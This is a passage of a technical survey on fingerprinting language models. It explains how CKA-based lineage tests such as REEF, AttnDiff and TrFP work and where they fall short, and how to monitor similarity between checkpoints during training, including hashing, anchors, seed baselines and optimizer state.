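The next step is to choose which layers to compare. REEF uses only layer 18, where Llama-2-7B had an average similarity of 0.997 to derived models and 0.222 to unrelated ones. The 18th layer is relatively closer to the output in a model with fewer layers, so it makes more sense to match layers by relative depth. Trying every pair of layers and reporting the highest similarity inflates the score, as we will see.

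Each layer produces one vector per token, but the comparison requires one per input. Tang and colleagues use the last token's vector, the only one that can depend on the whole input. With a chat template, the last token would be part of the template. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) instead averages the vectors of all tokens for language models. Either way, 200 inputs and a width of 4,096 give a matrix with 200 rows and 4,096 columns.

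Ordinary rounding barely changes REEF scores. Tang and colleagues reordered the weights of two models without changing their function and ran them in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The reordered copies would score 1 in exact arithmetic, and they still scored at least 0.9998. Quantization lowers the scores much more. When the researchers compared three models with versions compressed by GPTQ, a popular quantization method, the scores were only 0.73 to 0.85. If the suspect model is quantized, it makes sense to quantize the reference model the same way before comparing them.

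### Linear CKA

Column 7 of one model's matrix need not correspond to column 7 of another's, and the matrices may have different numbers of columns. Checkpoints from one training run do share their columns, so a plain cosine works for them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) avoids having to match columns by first comparing the inputs with each other inside each model.

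Let $X$ hold one model's activations and $Y$ the other's, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. With $n$ inputs, $XX^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table of the dot products between every two inputs. $YY^\top$ is also $n \times n$, however wide the second model is. Linear CKA is the cosine between these tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

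Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the sum of products from the cosine formula and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the length from the same formula, both computed with each table written out as one long list. The right-hand form gives the same value and takes less computation when there are more inputs than columns.

Suppose a model of width 1 maps three inputs to 1, 0 and −1, and a model of width 2 maps them to $(1,1)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(-1,1)$. The tables are

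$$XX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad YY^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2&0\\-2&4&-2\\0&-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The products add up to 4 and the lengths are 2 and 6.32, so the CKA is 0.32. If the second model had produced $(3,4)$, $(0,0)$ and $(-3,-4)$, its table would be 25 times the first model's and the CKA would be 1.

Rotating a model's vectors, reordering their entries or multiplying them all by one constant leaves CKA unchanged. So reordering the main vector's entries, which defeats Thakur and Khoury's weight signature, doesn't affect CKA. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score, which Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change can't tell apart any two sets of activations whose $n$ rows are linearly independent. Such a measure would be useless with 200 inputs and 4,096 columns.

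Kornblith and colleagues developed CKA to find matching layers in networks trained from different seeds, and it does this well. This is a drawback for a lineage test, which should not match these networks because they are independent models.

### REEF

Zhang, Liu and colleagues first trained a classifier on Llama-2-7B's layer-18 activations to tell true answers from false ones, then applied it to other models' activations. It was right about 80% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on unrelated models. But it worked only on vectors with 4,096 entries, so it couldn't be used on the pruned Sheared-Llama models, whose vectors have 2,048 or 2,560. REEF replaces the classifier with linear CKA, computed on 200 TruthfulQA inputs.

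Llama-2-7B's scores, averaged over layers, were 0.96 against derived models and 0.24 against unrelated ones such as Qwen-1.5-7B, Baichuan-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Llemma-7B, which scored only 0.23 with the *HuRef* invariants, scored 0.996 with REEF. The Sheared-Llama models scored at least 0.93. EvoLLM-JP-7B, made by averaging the weights of three models, scored between 0.94 and 0.96 against each parent. Zhang and colleagues tried to evade REEF by training a model to move its activations away from the original's, but this left the model unusable.

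FuseLLM-7B learned from the output probabilities of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. Its weights have cosines of 0.9997, 0.02 and 0 with theirs, so only Llama-2-7B seems to have contributed weights. REEF gives CKA scores of 0.9996, 0.67 and 0.62, which the REEF paper counts as identifying all three sources. A CKA of 0.9996 corresponds to an angle of less than two degrees, so FuseLLM-7B and Llama-2-7B must have nearly the same CKA with any third model. On the same inputs and layer, Llama-2-7B would therefore score between 0.65 and 0.69 against OpenLLaMA and between 0.60 and 0.64 against MPT-7B. So the scores of 0.67 and 0.62 are about what independent models get, and are no evidence that OpenLLaMA or MPT-7B contributed to FuseLLM-7B.

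Tang and colleagues re-ran REEF. The fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B again scored at least 0.995, but five of the six Sheared-Llama models scored only 0.42 to 0.67. They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven newer models with each other. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs averaged 0.718. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, the threshold below which REEF classifies models as unrelated. Newer models may resemble each other more, but this would need a separate test.

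### The sample-size trap

Some of the similarity between unrelated models comes from the formula. Suppose each of two models assigns a random vector of 4,096 entries to each of 200 inputs. Random vectors this long are almost perpendicular, so each model's table of similarities between inputs has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else. The cosine between the two tables is therefore close to 1.

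Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices. If both have width $d$, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{random}}\approx\frac{d}{n+d+1}$$

For a width of 4,096, the formula gives 0.95 with 200 inputs and 0.09 with 40,960 inputs. Tang and colleagues measured 0.976 for unrelated Gaussian vectors of width 8,192 with 200 inputs, which matches the formula.

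Real activations have a lower floor than this, or REEF could not have found 0.22 for unrelated models with 200 inputs. They vary mostly along a few directions, so the width in the formula should be an effective width:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the activations along perpendicular directions. If a layer's variance were spread evenly over 50 directions, with none in the rest, the floor with 200 inputs would be about 0.20. The effective width varies between layers and models, so two raw CKA scores can differ just because their floors do.

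The simplest remedy is to use more inputs, but running a large model on 40,000 of them takes time. An unbiased estimator is cheaper. It sets the diagonals of the two tables to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and replaces the numerator of CKA with

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\,\mathbf 1\right]$$

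where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The two terms under the square root in the denominator change in the same way. The result, called debiased CKA, can be slightly negative. For the Gaussian vectors it came to 0.001.

The correction was much smaller on real models. In the test of 14 base and instruction-tuned models, debiasing lowered the average similarity from 0.718 to 0.646 for unrelated pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 for related pairs. So most of the similarity between those unrelated models is real, and a better estimator can't remove it.

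Another remedy is to measure the floor directly by shuffling. Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity, and found that ordinary CKA barely changed when they mixed up which recording belonged to which image. Gröger and colleagues turn this kind of check into a statistical test:

1. Compute the similarity $s$ of the two models as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's matrix, so that its activations no longer match the other model's inputs, and compute the similarity again. Do this, say, 200 times.
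3. Sort all 201 scores in ascending order and take the 191st as the threshold $\tau$, for a 5% error rate.
4. Report the calibrated score $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0 if $s$ is below $\tau$.

With a threshold of 0.95, a raw score of 0.97 becomes 0.4. The p-value is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as $s$, counting $s$ itself, so it can't be lower than 1/201.

Shuffling can also correct for a search over layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average, so correcting each pair separately isn't enough. The auditor has to repeat the whole search after each shuffle, using the same shuffle for every layer, and compare the highest original score with the highest score from each shuffle.

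However, a small p-value doesn't show descent, because the test only checks whether the two models' responses to the same inputs are related at all. Independent models that both process language competently will easily pass. Gröger and colleagues found above-chance similarity in which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours, even between language models and image models.

### AttnDiff: how attention shifts between paired prompts

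AttnDiff tries to remove what unrelated models have in common by measuring only how a model reacts to a small change in a prompt. Each of its 60 probes is a pair of prompts that differ in one word, such as a sentence saying that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. Every attention head produces a table showing how much each token draws on each earlier one. The method subtracts the table for the first prompt from the table for the second, which cancels much of what depends only on the shared wording. If the prompts have different numbers of tokens, the method first uses averaging to make the tables the same size.

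The method keeps the three largest singular values of each difference. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so this gives 3,072 numbers per pair of prompts. The method then compares models using linear CKA, with pairs of prompts in place of single inputs. Processing a 7B model takes about five minutes on one GPU.

The subtraction clearly helps. It raised Llemma-7B's score against Llama-2-7B from 0.29 to 0.99 and lowered the average for eight unrelated models from 0.37 to 0.16. But Zhang and colleagues also used these eight models and 11 derived ones to compare settings. For example, prompts of 10 words instead of 30 would have raised the unrelated average to 0.34. Since the same models appear in the main tests, those results are probably somewhat optimistic.

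In the larger test, with 36 derived and 33 unrelated models, AttnDiff had an AUC of 0.988 and REEF 0.987. The difference is no real improvement, since it amounts to about two of the 1,188 possible pairings of a derived with an unrelated model. The scores also overlap more than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract's example, related models score above 0.98 and unrelated ones below 0.22, but the precision at a threshold of 0.25 implies that eight of the 33 unrelated models scored 0.25 or higher.

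One set of scores is inconsistent. The paper gives FuseLLM-7B a score of 0.996 against Llama-2-7B and 0.785 against MPT-7B, but gives Llama-2-7B only 0.22 against MPT-7B. By the same geometry as before, the first and third scores limit the second to at most 0.30. Unless the comparisons used different probes or model versions, at least one of the three scores is wrong.

### Computational trajectories: how each layer changes the vector

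Tang and colleagues address the resemblance between unrelated models in a different way. Two models may arrive at similar activations through different steps, so their method, TrFP, measures the steps. If $h^{(l)}$ is the last token's vector after $l$ blocks, TrFP computes three numbers for each block and input:

$$\rho^{(l)}=\frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert}\qquad \delta^{(l)}=\rho^{(l)}-\rho^{(l-1)}\qquad e^{(l)}=\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(0)}\rVert$$

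Here $\rho$ is the size of the block's change relative to the incoming vector, $\delta$ is the difference between this block's $\rho$ and the previous block's, and $e$ is the distance from the starting point. If the vector goes from $(3,4)$ to $(3,9)$ and back to $(3,4)$, the two blocks have $\rho$ of 1 and 0.53. For the second block, $\delta$ is −0.47 and $e$ is 0, because the vector is back where it started. All three use only lengths, which reordering the entries can't change.

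For each block, the method subtracts the average over all inputs, leaving only the differences between inputs, and puts the three numbers on a common scale. It then matches the blocks of two models by relative depth. For each pair of matched blocks and each input, it takes the cosine between one model's three numbers and the other's, and it averages these cosines. The method doesn't use CKA, so it avoids CKA's sample-size bias. Results fluctuate with 10 to 20 inputs, but with 100 to 200 they are close to those with 1,000. The fingerprint of Llama-2-7B has 19,200 numbers, compared with 819,200 for REEF.

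The main test used eight models from each of seven families, including merged, quantized and distilled versions. Tang and colleagues compared each family's base model and instruction-tuned model with the other 55 models, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs.

| Method | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Unrelated pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 0% |
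| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 28.6% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% |

All three methods scored every related pair at 0.5 or higher, so TrFP made no errors on this test. TrFP is much better at separating unrelated models, but the last column exaggerates its advantage because a threshold of 0.5 is much too low for AttnDiff on these models. A higher threshold might have separated the pairs better. The 672 unrelated pairs also come from only 21 combinations of families, so they provide less evidence than 672 independent pairs would.

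TrFP scores also stayed high after models were modified. Llemma-7B scored 0.9995 against Llama-2-7B, the Sheared-Llama models at least 0.88, and the three GPTQ-quantized models between 0.83 and 0.92. Merging lowered the score most, with EvoLLM-JP-7B scoring about 0.80 against each of its parents.

Weight fingerprints were still better at distinguishing unrelated models. In the same test, the flattened weight cosine averaged 0.034 for unrelated pairs and the *HuRef* invariants averaged 0.003, with no false matches at the 0.5 threshold. But the cosine missed seven of 84 related pairs and the invariants missed six of 98, all of which TrFP caught. An auditor who has the weights can compute both kinds of fingerprint, and should look more closely at any pair on which they disagree.

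## Comparing fingerprints across training steps

Comparing checkpoints from one training run is easier than comparing models of unknown origin, because training doesn't reorder the hidden units, so plain cosine similarity works for both weights and activations. Telling whether a change is unusual is harder, because the weights change at every step and a sudden change in similarity may come from the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the spacing of the checkpoints or a faulty file.

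### Hash every checkpoint first

Faulty files are the easiest of these to rule out. *Lagged Coupling* requires hashing the weights of every checkpoint and accepts the series only if all the hashes differ. The Pythia-2.8B files mentioned at the start failed this check. Checking the file sizes or whether the files load would not have revealed the fault.

The checkpoints in a series can all have different hashes and still belong to the wrong model. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026) found this by tracing a fault in Pythia's checkpoints through five generations of uploads. Pythia's developers published a standard version of the model and a "deduplicated" one, meant to learn from text without duplicate documents. In the latest upload of the standard version, the single-file copies of the weights are identical at every step. The copies split across several files change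 from step to step, but each is the deduplicated model's copy for that step. Their hashes all differ, so they pass the check and produce a smooth, believable curve for the wrong model. To catch this, we have to compare the hashes with those of sibling models too.

Hashes also miss near-copies. The repeated single-file weights differ slightly from the deduplicated model's final weights, but the cosine between the two is above 0.99. Li measured a cosine of about 0.45 between intact standard and deduplicated models from an earlier generation. Computing one cosine between the final checkpoints of sibling models would therefore have exposed the problem. The developers were repairing the files when Li wrote.

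A first check for duplicate weights doesn't require downloading them. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, has a Pythia-2.8B repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The repository includes a small pointer file that lists the SHA-256 hash of the weight file. Matching hashes show that two files are duplicates, but different hashes don't rule out identical weights, because saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. The full check should load the weights and hash the numbers themselves, in a fixed order and number format.

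### Fix the inputs, the number format and the spacing

The text in the probe set also affects how much change shows up between checkpoints. *PRISM* (2026) compares models before and after mid-training, a stage of further training on selected data. At the last layer of a 40-layer model, CKA between the two was about 0.63 on school mathematics problems but about 0.89 on Wikipedia text. Reinforcement learning after that stage hardly changed the activations, with CKA above 0.998 on every kind of text. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of text makes a change less likely to go unnoticed.

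The number format, software and batch size should also stay the same throughout. Running one checkpoint twice shows how much the arithmetic alone changes the result. Differences between checkpoints that are smaller than this are not evidence that the model changed.

Whoever trains the model has to choose the checkpoint spacing in advance, and checkpoints may miss an event shorter than the gap between them. Early in training, Pythia-160M temporarily does worse than chance on a test in which it has to work out who received an object, but checkpoints every 1,000 steps were too far apart to show this properly. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, the Hugging Face user teys7007 retrained the model with a checkpoint every 50 steps and found the low point at step 2,850.

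Unequal gaps between checkpoints can also make similarity scores misleading. In Pythia, the gap before step 1,000 is 488 steps and the gap after it is 1,000, so similarity between neighbouring checkpoints may drop there just because the model had about twice as long to change. Scores are comparable only over equal gaps, so the period before step 1,000 has to be treated separately in Pythia.

### Compare with the previous checkpoint and with an anchor

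Each checkpoint needs two comparisons, one with its predecessor and one with an anchor, a checkpoint that stays fixed for the whole series. To see why, suppose that ten successive comparisons with the predecessor all give a cosine of 0.99, which is an angle of 8.1°. If every turn continues in the same direction, the angles add up and the cosine between the first and last fingerprints is

$$\cos(10\times 8.1^\circ)=0.15$$

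If the turns are unrelated, the result is very different. Each new fingerprint is then 0.99 times the old one plus a piece perpendicular to everything before it (for fingerprints of length 1). The new piece contributes nothing to the product with the first fingerprint, so each step just multiplies the cosine by 0.99:

$$0.99^{10}=0.90$$

If every second turn undoes the one before, the last fingerprint equals the first and their cosine is 1. The predecessor scores are the same in all three cases, although the model has almost completely changed in one and is back where it started in another.

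Comparing each checkpoint with the anchor isn't enough either. Two checkpoints that both have a cosine of 0.5 with the anchor are 60° from it, but they can be anywhere from 0° to 120° apart. The cosine with the anchor may therefore stay flat while the model is still changing a lot.

The checkpoint at step 0 is an informative anchor only early in training. Once the cosine with this random starting point is close to zero, it can stay there however the model changes later. A checkpoint from after the rapid early changes works better, and the final one is useful for looking back. In fine-tuning, the natural anchor is the pretrained model, which *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses to measure drift with CKA after each pass through the data.

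Anyone who has stored all the fingerprints can also compare every checkpoint with every other. Pythia's 154 checkpoints make 11,781 pairs, which take little compute to compare if the fingerprints are compact. In a heat map of the results, a period of little change appears as a bright block, and a return to an earlier state appears as a bright patch away from the diagonal.

### Leap+Verify: labelling periods of training

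*Leap+Verify* (McEntire, 2026) aimed to speed up training by jumping ahead. It used predecessor scores to label periods of training as stable, transitional or chaotic, and these labels were meant to identify when a jump would work.

Every 50 steps, the method runs the model on 100 fixed sentences and joins the final hidden states into one long vector $a_t$. The score is its cosine with the vector from 50 steps earlier:

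$$s_t=\frac{a_t\cdot a_{t-50}}{\lVert a_t\rVert\,\lVert a_{t-50}\rVert}$$

A score above an upper threshold is labeled stable, one below a lower threshold is labeled chaotic, and anything in between is labeled transitional. McEntire set the thresholds using early GPT-2 runs but doesn't report their values, so anyone who wants to use the labels has to recalibrate the thresholds.

The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion. McEntire trained both from random weights on Wikipedia articles for 2,000 steps, with five seeds each, and saved 40 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint without a chaotic label, the method predicted the weights $K$ steps ahead by continuing the latest change in a straight line:

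$$\hat\theta_{t+K}=\theta_t+\frac{K}{50}\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-50})$$

It then measured the predicted model's loss, its average error in predicting held-out text, and compared this with the loss before the jump.

| Model and label | Checkpoints per run | Loss fell after a 5-step jump | Loss stayed within 5% after a 25-step jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, chaotic | 1.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
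| GPT-2, transitional | 24.0 | 9% | 44% |
| GPT-2, stable | 13.4 | 24% | 75% |
| Qwen, chaotic | 25.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen, transitional | 12.4 | 37% | 95% |

(The five Qwen runs had only five stable checkpoints between them. The first checkpoint of each run has no label because it has no predecessor.)

Within GPT-2, the labels did help predict how well a jump would work, since jumps from stable checkpoints worked better than jumps from transitional ones. Each label also appeared at nearly the same step in every run. The switch from chaotic to transitional varied by at most 50 steps, or one checkpoint interval, between seeds.

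The same label meant different things in the two models, since Qwen's transitional checkpoints were easier to extrapolate from than GPT-2's stable ones. The paper also says that no prediction method works in chaotic periods, but its experiments did not include checkpoints from those periods.

The tests of the jumps are also weak. They compare the predicted model with the model before the jump, not with the one that $K$ real training steps would have produced. A jump that left the weights unchanged would pass the 5% test every time. Even in the best case, 63% of the five-step jumps failed to lower the loss. The reported losses are also suspicious. Qwen's final loss of 0.81 means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 44%, which is hard to believe after 35 minutes of training from scratch. Perhaps the calculation included padding tokens, which are very easy to predict.

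McEntire also tried to extrapolate from the optimizer's memory of recent adjustments, but GPT-2's loss came out between 122 and 10,764 times too high. The paper concludes that this kind of prediction fails at every scale. However, the printed formula leaves out the learning rate of 0.00005 and adds the adjustment, whereas the optimizer subtracts it. If the code follows the printed formula, the extrapolated steps were 20,000 times too long and in the wrong direction, which would explain the failure.

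The learning rate schedule could also explain the timing of the labels, and more simply. The learning rate rose for 100 steps and then fell for the rest of the run, so the activations would tend to change less and less anyway. All five runs used the same schedule, which could be why their boundaries match so closely. McEntire attributes the match to the optimization problem itself, but the experiment never varied the schedule, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

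### Earlier work: weight trajectories and latent states

Monitoring training this way predates today's language models. In *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, Schürholt and Borth (2020) asked whether distances between checkpoints reveal which run each checkpoint came from and the order in which they were saved. They trained two kinds of tiny network to recognize handwritten digits, with 250 seeds for each kind. They pooled the checkpoints and repeatedly merged the closest groups until 250 groups were left.

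Each group contained checkpoints from only one run, so the sorting was perfect. Sorting is easy when random starting points are far apart and each run stays near its own. The order of the checkpoints was much harder to recover. For the convolutional networks, 69% of the steps from one checkpoint to the next came out in the right order, but for the plain feed-forward networks only 36% did. The ordering method relies on the changes getting smaller as training goes on, and the feed-forward networks were still changing noticeably at the end.

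*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduces each checkpoint to 14 summary numbers, such as the average size and spread of the weights, and fits a hidden Markov model to the resulting sequences. The model represents training as passing through a small number of latent states, each with its own typical values for the 14 numbers. In the model, the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

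In one task, a small transformer learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Of 40 runs with different seeds, two took the most direct path through the states and reached high accuracy after about 1,800 training epochs. Another 34 passed through one extra state and took about 2,950, and the remaining four made a longer detour and took about 5,450. The share of time a run spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in how long it took, but only 5% for ordinary digit recognition, where every run followed the same path. Hu and colleagues point out that these figures describe finished runs and are not forecasts. Adding normalization layers and using smaller batches removed the detours and made the model learn about 30 times faster.

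Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to their 50 Pythia runs. In 48 of them, the model moved through five states in order. The other two, both with 410 million weights, fell back to an earlier state. Both had spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. They had left the normal path long before their accuracy dropped.

This is of limited use as an early warning, though, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the training, to predict a run's outcome. A regression on the states explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the 410-million-weight models, but there were only ten of them, and the two failures account for much of the variation.

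### Following individual features

A single similarity score doesn't say what has changed. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, instead followed individual features, directions in the activations that correspond to patterns such as plural nouns. They used a crosscoder, which learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds every activation vector from a few of them:

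$$\hat a^{(t)}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{(t)}+b^{(t)}$$

The number $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ responds to input $x$ and is the same for all checkpoints. The vector $d_i^{(t)}$ differs at each checkpoint $t$. Its length shows how strongly the feature is present at that point in training, and comparing its direction between checkpoints shows how far the feature has turned.

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed at random initialization and gradually faded, but most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Feature directions before and after that step were nearly perpendicular, so step 0 makes a poor anchor. After step 1,000, the features turned slowly enough that their final directions still resembled the early ones. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between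 steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so "around step 1,000" is only a rough estimate. The paper also reports that most features persisted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that formed at that step could be present in at most 66% of them. Most features that formed then must therefore have lasted almost to the end.

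*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the weights of the final matrix, which turns the model's last vector into token probabilities. The paper measures six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the features turned, and looks for a period when all six were high. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, that period fell between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly steps 500 to 1,600.

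They tested this result without training any more models, by shifting each of the six curves in time by a random amount, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. Each curve kept its shape, but peaks coincided only by chance. The observed peak was higher than nearly all the peaks from shifted curves, with p-values of 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest. For OLMo-2-7B, a model from another developer, the p-value was 0.12, so a similar peak there could be due to chance.

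The choice of checkpoints had a large effect on how many features peaked early and then decayed. The share was 24% in the main analysis of Pythia-1B, but only 0.02% when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256.

### False alarms

The reorganization that He, Shen and colleagues found coincides with the end of warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises to its maximum. They therefore trained small models in which they varied the learning rate of only the final matrix. The typical feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. The final losses differed by at most 0.06, so a change in the learning rate can move an apparent milestone with little effect on how good the model ends up.

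Halving the length of the warmup did not move the peak, but the effect may have been too small to detect with this checkpoint spacing. Halving the warmup only doubles the learning rate at each early step, and a fourfold increase had moved the peak by just one checkpoint. There was also only one run for each setting.

The learning rate also affects the size of the changes. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of each Pythia checkpoint for tasks such as identifying parts of speech. They then measured the angle between the classifiers from consecutive checkpoints. The angle roughly followed the learning-rate schedule. It peaked around step 2,000, near the end of warmup, and fell to about 20° by the end of training.

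For weights, we can estimate the effect. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) analyses the balance that results, in which the gradient updates restore the length that the decay removes. Suppose the updates are mostly noise, the learning rate is $\eta$ and the decay setting is $\lambda$. Each step then keeps a share $1-\eta\lambda$ of the old vector and replaces the rest with something unrelated, so after $n$ steps

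$$\cos(w_t,w_{t+n})\approx(1-\eta\lambda)^n$$

With $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the cosine over 1,000 steps is 0.970. Halving the learning rate raises it to 0.985. The curve then looks as if the model suddenly became more stable, though only the learning rate changed, so the learning rate should be on the same plot as the similarity scores.

Changes of scale can also mislead. If every activation grows by 10%, the straight-line distance between the two fingerprints is 10% of the original length, but the cosine is still 1. He, Shen and colleagues remove this effect by centering and rescaling the matrix at each checkpoint before comparing. A cosine can also hide changes when one entry is much larger than the rest. The vectors $(100, 1, 1)$ and $(100, -1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.9996, even though two of the three entries have changed sign. Subtracting each entry's average over the probe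 set removes a large constant of this kind. Recording the vector's length separately shows whether the scale has changed.

A repeated training run can drift away from the original even with the same starting weights and data. Li restarted Pythia-70M from its published starting weights, with the same data but fewer and different GPUs. The cosine with the published model was 0.9999 at step 128, 0.990 at step 512 and 0.933 at step 1,000. Rounding differences that build up over training probably explain much of this. With the standard text collection instead of the deduplicated one, the cosine at step 1,000 was 0.922. Most of the drop from 1 therefore also occurred with the right data, but someone who saw only the 0.922 could easily have blamed it all on the data.

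### Setting thresholds with other seeds

The best way to find out what is normal is to repeat the run with other seeds:

1. Keep everything else the same, including the architecture, learning-rate schedule, batch size, checkpoint steps and probe set.
2. Compute the predecessor and anchor curves for each run. Compare these curves with each other, not the weights of different runs, which are far apart from the start.
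3. At each step, take the average and standard deviation over all the runs, including the one under examination. Express each run's score as a number of standard deviations from the average.
4. Note the largest deviation in each run. The run under examination is unusual only if its largest deviation exceeds those of all the others.

The last step is needed because a long series has many chances for a false alarm. With ten reference runs, an ordinary eleventh run has a 1 in 11 chance of having the lowest score at any given step. Over Pythia's 153 predecessor comparisons, that would produce about 14 false alarms. Using each run's largest deviation reduces this to a 1 in 11 chance of one false alarm for the whole series. That is still 9%, so an alarm based on ten reference runs can justify a closer look but not much more.

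Some measurements, such as the table of CKA scores between a model's own layers, vary so little between seeds that even a small deviation is worth checking. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares these tables for three seeds after 10 billion tokens of training and finds correlations above 0.99. But three seeds are too few to show what a rare, harmless run looks like. In the addition task of Hu and colleagues, two of the 40 runs took the fastest path. If 5% of all runs take that path, a set of five runs has only a 23% chance of including one.

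Training a large model ten times is rarely affordable, and smaller models are only a partial substitute. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the curves of angles between consecutive checkpoints had an average correlation of 0.94 across models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Latent states fitted to the 31-million-weight runs could also be used to identify the two failed 410-million-weight runs, though states fitted to the 14-million-weight runs were not reliable for this. Correlation compares only the shapes of the curves, but a threshold also depends on their level. McEntire's thresholds from GPT-2 produced labels that meant something different in a model 12 times larger. Small models can give a rough idea of when to expect large changes, but the threshold should come from runs of models the same size as the one being tracked.

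## Training state that a checkpoint's fingerprint does not show

For fixed inputs, weight and activation fingerprints depend only on a model's weights, so two checkpoints with identical weights have identical fingerprints and give identical answers. They can still learn differently from the next batch of data, because a training step also uses information outside the weights.

When someone resumes training from a checkpoint, a hash can confirm that the program loaded the right weights, but the run may still go differently than it would have without the interruption.

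### What the training state adds to the weights

The training state is everything that affects the next training step. In most language-model runs, it includes the following besides the weights:

| Part of the training state | What it does | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer memory | Helps set the size and direction of each weight's next change | The first updates have the wrong size |
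| Step counter and schedule | Determine the learning rate | The learning rate jumps |
| Random-number state | Controls shuffling and other deliberate randomness | The run makes different random choices |
| Data position | Determines which text comes next | The run repeats or skips text |
| Partly accumulated gradients | Hold the effect of batches that have not yet changed the weights | Those batches have no effect |
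| Loss scale | Keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit training | Gradients vanish, or overflow and cost the run an update |
| Averaged weights, if the run keeps them | Provide a smoothed copy of the model | The average starts again |

(A gradient measures how the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. Each weight has its own.)

The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, recommends saving the optimizer's state as well as the weights to resume training later. The common optimizer Adam keeps two numbers per weight, or 14 billion for a model with seven billion weights. Published checkpoints often leave these out to save space.

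Some smaller parts of the training state are easy to overlook. One training program may use several random-number generators, and AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training* lists separate ones for Python, NumPy, PyTorch and Megatron. The optimizer's step counter can also differ from the number of batches. *CropCop* (2026) reports that the program training its plant-disease classifier skipped ten updates because of its 16-bit arithmetic, so a step counter calculated from the number of batches would have been off by ten.

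Loading only the weights is sometimes intentional. According to NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, the training library Megatron Bridge has one setting that resumes a run and another that loads the weights and starts everything else afresh. Both settings load the same weights, so a fingerprint taken straight after loading can't show that someone picked the wrong one.

### Two Adam memories with the same update

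For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a new gradient $g$ changes them to

$$m' = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g \qquad v' = 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2$$

The optimizer then moves the weight by the learning rate times $m'/\sqrt{v'}$, in the direction that should reduce the loss. The full formula also has a bias correction, which compensates for both averages starting at zero, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. These terms usually make little difference late in training, so we ignore them here.

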